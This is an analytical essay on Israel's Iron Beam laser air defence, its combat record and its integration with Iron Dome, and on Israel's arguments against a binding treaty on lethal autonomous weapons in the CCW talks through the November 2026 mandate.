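Israel made its first laser interceptions in combat with machines that were smaller or earlier than Iron Beam. Israel Hayom's *How Israel's secret laser weapon went from lab to battlefield* (2025) reports that on 7 October 2023 the head of the air force's laser division, whom it calls Major G., phoned a defence executive to ask whether Iron Beam could be ready sooner. Rafael and the ministry adapted what they had, and G. and a few officers worked out how to use the adapted system, starting, he said, from zero knowledge. A crew of reservists then used it against Hezbollah in autumn 2024.

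The ministry kept the laser interceptions secret until May 2025. The Israel Ministry of Defense's *Scores of Enemy Threats Intercepted by High Power Lasers* (2025) attributes them to prototypes, which it distinguishes from the "more powerful Iron Beam". The military said the lasers had intercepted about 40 drones, and the ministry said that no Iron Beam components had been involved, according to Defense News' *Israel claims drone interceptions with high power lasers* (2025). TWZ nevertheless calls the weapon an interim Iron Beam. The ministry declined to say which models it had used. One candidate is Lite Beam, a related 10-kilowatt laser with a shorter range than Iron Beam, which the ministry and Rafael announced as operational in June 2025. The official statement cites "outstanding interception rates" but doesn't include the number of drones the crews tried to hit, so outsiders can't calculate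 a rate.

In September 2025 the ministry announced that it had finished developing Iron Beam itself, and on 28 December it delivered the first system to the army. Defence Minister Israel Katz said the laser had reached "full operational maturity", and the ministry's director general said many more were already in production, according to Breaking Defense's *Israel's new laser system goes active*.

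War with Iran and Hezbollah followed about two months later. On 2 March 2026 Calcalist, citing unnamed defence sources, reported that Iron Beam had helped to intercept fire from Lebanon. About a week later the same outlet reported, in *Iron Beam remains unused despite renewed drone threat from Iran and Lebanon*, that the laser had not intercepted anything. Army Recognition judged that the flashes in videos offered as proof of laser interceptions could equally come from ordinary interceptors. Globes described a forged clip in which a bright beam knocks out one missile after another, although the real beam is invisible.

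On 12 March the army said that Israel had not used Iron Beam in the war and that it was not ready for regular use, according to The Jerusalem Post. The newspaper later reported only that the army was not using it regularly, which does not rule out a few shots. On 1 May the air force cited its figure of 14 batteries to explain the limited use, The Jerusalem Post reported. The day before, the Financial Times had reported that Israel had sent a version of Iron Beam to the United Arab Emirates, according to *The Global Laser Weapon Wave* in the specialist newsletter Laser Wars. Almost nothing is public about how it performed there.

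Bihler reports that in the mid-2026 trial that put the laser under Iron Dome's BMC, the ministry and Rafael ran joint scenarios with both weapons. The ministry withheld technical details, and its account doesn't make clear whether the laser destroyed live targets in these runs. The trial is better evidence that the two systems can share a control post than that they can defeat a large salvo together.

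In August, a senior defence official disclosed that the army had received only one Iron Beam and that it was still not operational. The ministry had ordered no more, according to *Iron Beam delivered to IDF, but 'game-changing' laser shield remains offline* (Zomer, 2026). Rafael officials said that the system still needed adjustments, although their chairman had estimated earlier in the year that the process would take several days. Calcalist now put full readiness three to four years away and said that the army had not used the laser at all in the latest war with Hezbollah, according to *система лазерной ПРО "Ор Эйтан" станет полностью боеготовой лишь через несколько лет* (NEWSru.co.il, 2026). Yet a NEWSru.co.il headline of 18 March had said that the army had officially confirmed the laser's part in "operational activity" for the first time. The two reports are compatible if that activity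 involved no interceptions.

Iron Beam could not protect the whole north because there were too few units. But the shortage doesn't explain why the army apparently left even one laser idle while, as Globes describes, drones flew around Kiryat Shmona until helicopters or soldiers with rifles shot them down. In 2024 the army had found even a handful of weaker prototypes worth using. The August account, that the laser was unfinished, better explains the idle laser. It also suggests that "full operational maturity" in December meant that the laser had passed its trials, not that a crew could rely on it in a war.

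More recent reports are more hopeful. In autumn 2026 the defence minister was told that a laser would soon start work on the northern border, at first against drones steered through a fibre-optic cable, which are immune to radio jamming. Walla's *מערכת לייזר חדשה תוצב בקרוב בגבול הצפון* describes it as a new system, so it may not be Iron Beam. On 10 November The Jerusalem Post's *Israel to expand Iron Beam use* reported strong progress in building more Iron Beams and, citing unnamed sources, said that lasers would be more closely integrated into war plans by the end of the year. This need not contradict Zomer, who wrote that Rafael was still making units even though the ministry had placed no further order. A production deal from late 2024, worth about 2 billion shekels, may be paying for them. Some of The Jerusalem Post's sources still expect the laser to take several years to overtake Iron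 Dome as the main short-range defence.

### What the laser changes for the crew

The laser and the Tamir interceptor share one network, and Calcalist reports that soldiers in command vehicles must decide in real time which to use, though in heavy barrages they can use both at once. Greenberg says the choice depends on the type of threat, which systems are available, and cost. According to Globes, the original plan was to prefer the laser for any low-altitude threat. The army declined to tell Globes how it operates the systems, so it isn't known whether a laser shot needs the same operator approval as a Tamir launch.

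The crew may have very little time to choose. Suppose a rocket comes within the laser's reach 20 seconds before impact, a Tamir needs 10 seconds to reach it, and the interception has to happen at least 5 seconds before impact. The crew then has to launch the Tamir at least 15 seconds before impact, which is exactly when a beam that starts at once and needs 5 seconds would finish. If cloud delays the beam by 2 seconds, the crew has to launch the Tamir without knowing whether the laser will work, or rely on the laser with no backup. Launching the Tamir as well as using the laser is safer but saves no money. A computer could choose faster than a person, and a rule such as "laser first below a certain height" would in effect make the choice in advance. Drones stay in reach for minutes, so the crew can usually try the beam and wait.

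The price of a shot could also affect how readily a crew fires, though this is inference, since Israel has published nothing about its rules for the laser. With Tamirs, a false alarm like the one of March 2018 is expensive. If a laser shot costs $3, money is no longer a reason to hold fire on a doubtful target. In a large attack the crew would still have to ration the beam, because time spent on a harmless rocket delays the response to a dangerous one. Crews would therefore be most tempted to fire at doubtful targets when little is happening, which is also when an unidentified slow object is most likely to be a civilian drone or a light aircraft.

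Some features of the laser should make mistakes easier to catch, though this too is an inference from how it works. The laser can't fire at something its sensors don't detect, so a crew could check an infrared image of the target before approving the shot, and a ghost track produced by machine-gun fire might show nothing to aim at. A crew could also switch the beam off partway through the dwell time. Operators can order a Tamir to destroy itself in flight, as they did in 2015, but the missile is still lost and its debris falls to the ground. Stopping the beam avoids both problems, but the crew would have to do it within four or five seconds, and even the first second might damage a light aircraft or its pilot's eyes.

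## Israel's case against a ban on autonomous weapons

Israel argues its case mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. They have discussed lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) since 2014, in recent years through a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). In 2023 they gave the GGE three years to draft "a set of elements of an instrument", meaning the possible contents of an agreement that might or might not be legally binding. The GGE adopted its report on 4 September 2026. Israel did not block the report, but it opposes a binding treaty.

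### The humanitarian argument

Israel says autonomous weapons could make war less deadly for civilians. In *CCW GGE on Emerging Technologies*, Israel's statement to the 2019 meeting of CCW parties, Maayan suggested that these weapons might aim more precisely, cause less collateral damage and put fewer combatants and civilians at risk. In its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, Israel added that they could help armies comply with international humanitarian law (IHL).

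Neither text gives an example. Israel does not seem to have cited Iron Dome in Geneva, although it would be an obvious example. Israel did not mention the system in its statements of 2016, 2019 and 2024, or in its interventions of 1 September 2026 on the definition of LAWS and on human control. Eight years after Iron Dome's first interception, Maayan described the subject of the talks as "weapons that do not yet exist", which implies that Israel did not count Iron Dome as a LAWS.

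Iron Dome would in any case be weak evidence about weapons that look for people. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the Korean news weekly Hankyoreh 21, describes a system trained to recognise fighters with rifles. If the system learns to look for anyone holding a long, thin object, it may attack a civilian with an umbrella or crutches.

The humanitarian argument works best against a ban on all autonomous weapons, but the leading campaigners propose a narrower one. Human Rights Watch (2021) called for bans on systems that target people and on systems that by their nature operate without meaningful human control. States could keep other autonomous weapons, subject to rules that maintain meaningful human control. A precise weapon that spares civilians could be legal under this proposal, as long as it didn't target people.

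### Is existing law enough?

Israel holds that existing IHL fully applies to LAWS and is sufficient to regulate them. In practice it relies heavily on legal review of new weapons, which *Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (Yaron, 2016) described to the CCW. A military lawyer asks whether a new weapon can be used discriminately, whether it is calculated to cause unnecessary suffering, and whether customary law or a treaty that binds Israel specifically prohibits or restricts it. The lawyer can also attach conditions, which the army must write into its orders. Israel conducts these reviews even though it has not joined Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that requires them.

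Critics reply that existing law leaves a gap in accountability, because it places duties on states and people, not on machines. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that nobody can be meaningfully accountable without meaningful human control. Suppose a commander switches on a weapon that has passed its review and confines it to a sensible area, but the weapon mistakes a family for fighters and kills them. The commander did not intend the deaths and the programmers did not foresee them, so a criminal court may have nobody to convict.

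Israel answers that LAWS operate as people designed them. In *Human Element in the use of lethal force*, Segev (2019) told the GGE that whoever decides to use the weapon is responsible for using it lawfully. This identifies a responsible person, but it doesn't show that a court could punish that person for an error nobody expected. The same difficulty arises when an ordinary missile malfunctions, though, and in both cases the state remains responsible for its armed forces. The accountability gap is therefore more serious for criminal punishment than for compensation.

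Human Rights Watch adds that disagreement among states about what existing law requires is a reason to clarify that law. States disagree most about human control.

### Does the law require human control?

In its 2024 submission, Israel says that no rule of international law refers to "human control" over the use of weapons. It distinguishes IHL rules, such as prohibitions on particular weapons and rules on targeting, from concepts that may help armies follow them, such as control, predictability and reliability. In 2016 Yaron said that a weapon should be reliable and operate predictably. The two positions are compatible if Israel regards predictability as good practice rather than a separate legal test.

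The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes IHL worldwide, accepts part of this. It told the GGE on 1 September 2026 that IHL does not necessarily require people to control the weapon directly, but does require them to control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. This means they must be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. The wording comes from the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), which is an automatic transcript, not an official record.

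At the same meeting, Israel objected to a draft sentence requiring people to determine, from an attack's anticipated effects, that using a LAWS would comply with IHL. The Israeli delegate said that the law did not require such a determination, and that the paragraph should focus on the legal outcome, not how people reach it. A day later, according to Hankyoreh 21, Israel opposed part of a draft ban on using LAWS whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited as IHL requires. Of those two conditions, it wanted to keep only "limited". It argued that IHL requires only a reasonable effort to assess the expected harm from the information available before an attack.

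These two arguments don't fit together well. IHL judges attacks partly by how people decide to make them, which includes whether they made a reasonable effort to assess harm. The rule of proportionality compares the civilian harm and the military advantage that an attacker expects. A commander who expects to kill a crowd of civilians for a trivial gain breaks the rule by attacking, even if the crowd has already left. Since IHL binds people and not machines, a person must make the assessment.

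Israel is right that IHL contains no general rule requiring a person to approve each target. But an army probably could not comply with IHL without any human assessment. How early that assessment can come and how specific it has to be are open questions.

Austria said the draft ban had long been in the text without objection and merely reflected existing law. The United States called it redundant. The ban does not appear in the final report.

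### Context, and judgement before the attack

Israel also argues that judging whether a LAWS is legal requires knowing not just its capabilities but where and how an army will use it and what role people will play. This is plainly right for air defence, where firing automatically at fast ballistic objects over closed airspace is much safer than firing at slow objects near an airport, even if the same battery does both.

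But Israel checks in its own legal review whether a weapon can be used discriminately, so it already accepts that some weapons could fail in every context. The ban it opposed on 2 September also depended on context. The version in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) applied only where users could not anticipate and limit the weapons' effects "in the circumstances of their use". The context argument is a good reason not to ban whole classes of weapons, but it doesn't count against a clause like this one.

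Israel's view is that humans contribute throughout a weapon's life. Segev listed research, programming, testing, legal review and the decision to deploy. He added that the user should confine the weapon to a certain area or period if the law requires it. On 1 September, Israel said that people can exercise judgement through design, operating limits and mission planning, without supervising the weapon continuously.

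Norway replied that a decision made before activation is sometimes, but not always, enough. It cited the duty of constant care in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which requires people to reassess an attack when circumstances change. Pakistan feared that a commander could satisfy the draft rule by deciding in good faith that a weapon would behave lawfully, even if no one could restrain it afterwards.

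Singapore, rather than Israel, brought up air defence. Its delegate said that when threats arrive within seconds, a person is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully while the system is operating. Norway replied that it was not asking for constant direct control, but that people must be able to act on a new judgement whenever the law requires one.

Norway's argument is stronger, at least for a system like Iron Dome. The crew may have no time to think during a salvo, but between salvos it can add a no-fire zone for a diverted airliner or turn the system off. Article 57 doesn't bind Israel as a treaty rule, but the wording Israel proposed on 1 September would require LAWS to comply with the principle of precautions in attack. Under that principle, a crew that had set the system up properly would presumably still have to act if an airliner was diverted into the area an hour later.

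### Which weapons, and which forum?

Israel wants the talks to cover only lethal systems, as the GGE's name implies. Denmark pointed out that the IHL rules on weapons and methods of warfare don't depend on lethality. Belgium worried that this restriction would leave out weapons that are not inherently lethal, such as cyber weapons. According to SIPRI, the GGE's working definition would also not cover software that helps people choose targets. That omission matters more for Israel, which has reportedly used such software in Gaza.

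Israel also insists that the CCW is the right place for the talks. It says that the CCW brings together military, legal and technical experts, balances military needs against humanitarian ones, and includes many states, and that rival initiatives would fragment the rules. *Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems*, an article in a military ethics journal, objects that a few highly militarised states have used the CCW's consensus rule to water down reports and prevent progress.

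A treaty would not bind the main arms producers if they refused to join it, but the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) may never produce one because each of them has a veto there. The CCW also suits Israel because other states cannot outvote it.

### The September definition

*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the legal scholar Aurel Sari in EJIL: Talk!, quotes the definition that the GGE adopted. A LAWS is "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can find, choose and attack a target with fatal results "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

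The definition makes an exception when the people planning or carrying out an attack have themselves determined the specific target or group of targets. During the last week of talks, the chair proposed that the exception should also require them to determine the moment of engagement. Israel objected on 1 September. According to the United Nations transcript of that morning's meeting, which is also automatic and unofficial, its delegate said the essential question was "who determines the target to be engaged", not the precise moment at which the weapon carries out that decision. Israel's argument is that a person who has chosen the target has already made the critical judgement.

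China also resisted the addition, noting that armies since the First World War have used weapons that their targets set off. Nobody can know in advance when such a weapon will fire, so the change would have brought many non-autonomous weapons into the definition. Britain proposed referring to the circumstances of engagement instead. Israel was willing to consider this but wanted a qualifier to keep it from becoming too broad.

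On 4 September the chair put on record that the definition applies according to what a system can do, not its purpose or primary function. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, the chair also said that a formation the attackers have identified counts as a specific group of targets, but a category within which the system picks its own targets does not.

The 2025 draft said that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed". Israel preferred the order "control and human judgment", arguing that "human judgment and control" could imply continuous human control of the weapon. Pakistan feared that separating "human" from "control" would suggest that a machine could control itself. The final text apparently uses Israel's preferred order, since Türkiye used those words to describe it on the day of adoption. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls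 for Negotiations Growing* (2026) nevertheless describes the report as affirming that compliance with international law requires both human control and human judgement.

### Four cases

The main definition probably covers Iron Dome even when an operator approves each shot, because "capable of" would include an unused automatic mode, if the system has one. A Tamir interceptor normally destroys uncrewed objects, but it could bring down a crewed aircraft, and the chair ruled out relying on the system's primary purpose. The exception then probably applies, since a person has approved firing at a particular rocket. This assumes that approving a target amounts to determining it, but an operator who accepts every proposal within seconds has determined very little. Israel's test depends on who makes the decision and doesn't specify how much thought it needs.

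In automatic mode, people choose the areas Iron Dome protects and the system selects the individual rockets to intercept. On the chair's reading, that is a category of targets, so the exception doesn't apply and Iron Dome is probably a LAWS. That would not make it illegal, but Israel would have to use it in accordance with IHL and under control and human judgement, which is fairly easy when the targets are unguided rockets.

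For a laser used against drones, the answer again depends on whether a person or the machine chooses each drone, but timing matters more here. If an operator picks out a drone on an infrared image and the laser waits for a gap in the clouds before firing, the exception applies under Israel's test. The exception would not apply if the operator also had to determine the moment of engagement. Israel's position is reasonable for a wait of two seconds. But if the laser could wait ten minutes, a helicopter might enter the line of fire in that time, and Britain's wording would deal with that better.

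The laser may also be difficult to classify on its own. Sari argues that "operating together" is looser than the earlier "functionally integrated" and could cover parts of a network that only feed data to a weapon. Iron Beam has been tested under Iron Dome's control post, so the relevant system might include the radar, the computer and both weapons.

If an operator approves firing an interceptor at what may be a crewed aircraft, the exception probably takes the system outside the definition of a LAWS, although people's lives are at stake, as they were on Iran Air Flight 655. The operators would still have a duty under ordinary IHL to check what they were shooting at. If the system fires automatically, it is clearly a LAWS, and this is the hardest use to defend. The ICRC wanted to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, a test that rockets would meet but an unidentified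 slow aircraft would not.

Treaty supporters would probably regulate defences against munitions rather than exempt them. The 2021 proposal from Human Rights Watch has no stated exemption for defensive weapons, but its ban on targeting people would not cover a system that fires only at rockets. Its other ban covers systems that by their nature lack meaningful human control, and the campaign accepted in 2020 that Iron Dome seemed to have such control. The 2025 draft left open the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems", which could include air defences. An automatic mode could bring Iron Dome under new rules, but the leading proposals would be unlikely to ban it.

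### Israel's votes and the November mandate

Israel abstained when the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on lethal autonomous weapons systems in December 2023. A year later it voted for a broader resolution on military AI. In a 2025 submission, Israel cited that vote, encouraged further discussion and noted its endorsement of a US-led declaration on the responsible military use of AI. It listed a "responsible chain of human command and control" among the principles it described as widely shared. Israel is evidently more comfortable with such language in voluntary principles than in a treaty. By 2026 it had changed its vote on military AI from yes to no.

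The GGE's report went to the CCW's review conference in November 2026. By early September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties, a majority. The group complained that the report had already lost its references to ethics, predictability and explainability, and now covered only IHL rather than international law more broadly. It blamed Russia and the United States in particular, but Israel had also asked for the narrower legal scope.

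About 100 countries at the conference supported setting legally binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". On 21 November the parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years, without deciding whether it would be binding.

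Israel can therefore veto whatever the experts draft. Supporters of a treaty could still negotiate one outside the CCW, as states did with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. Israel never joined that ban, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would bind it only if it joined.
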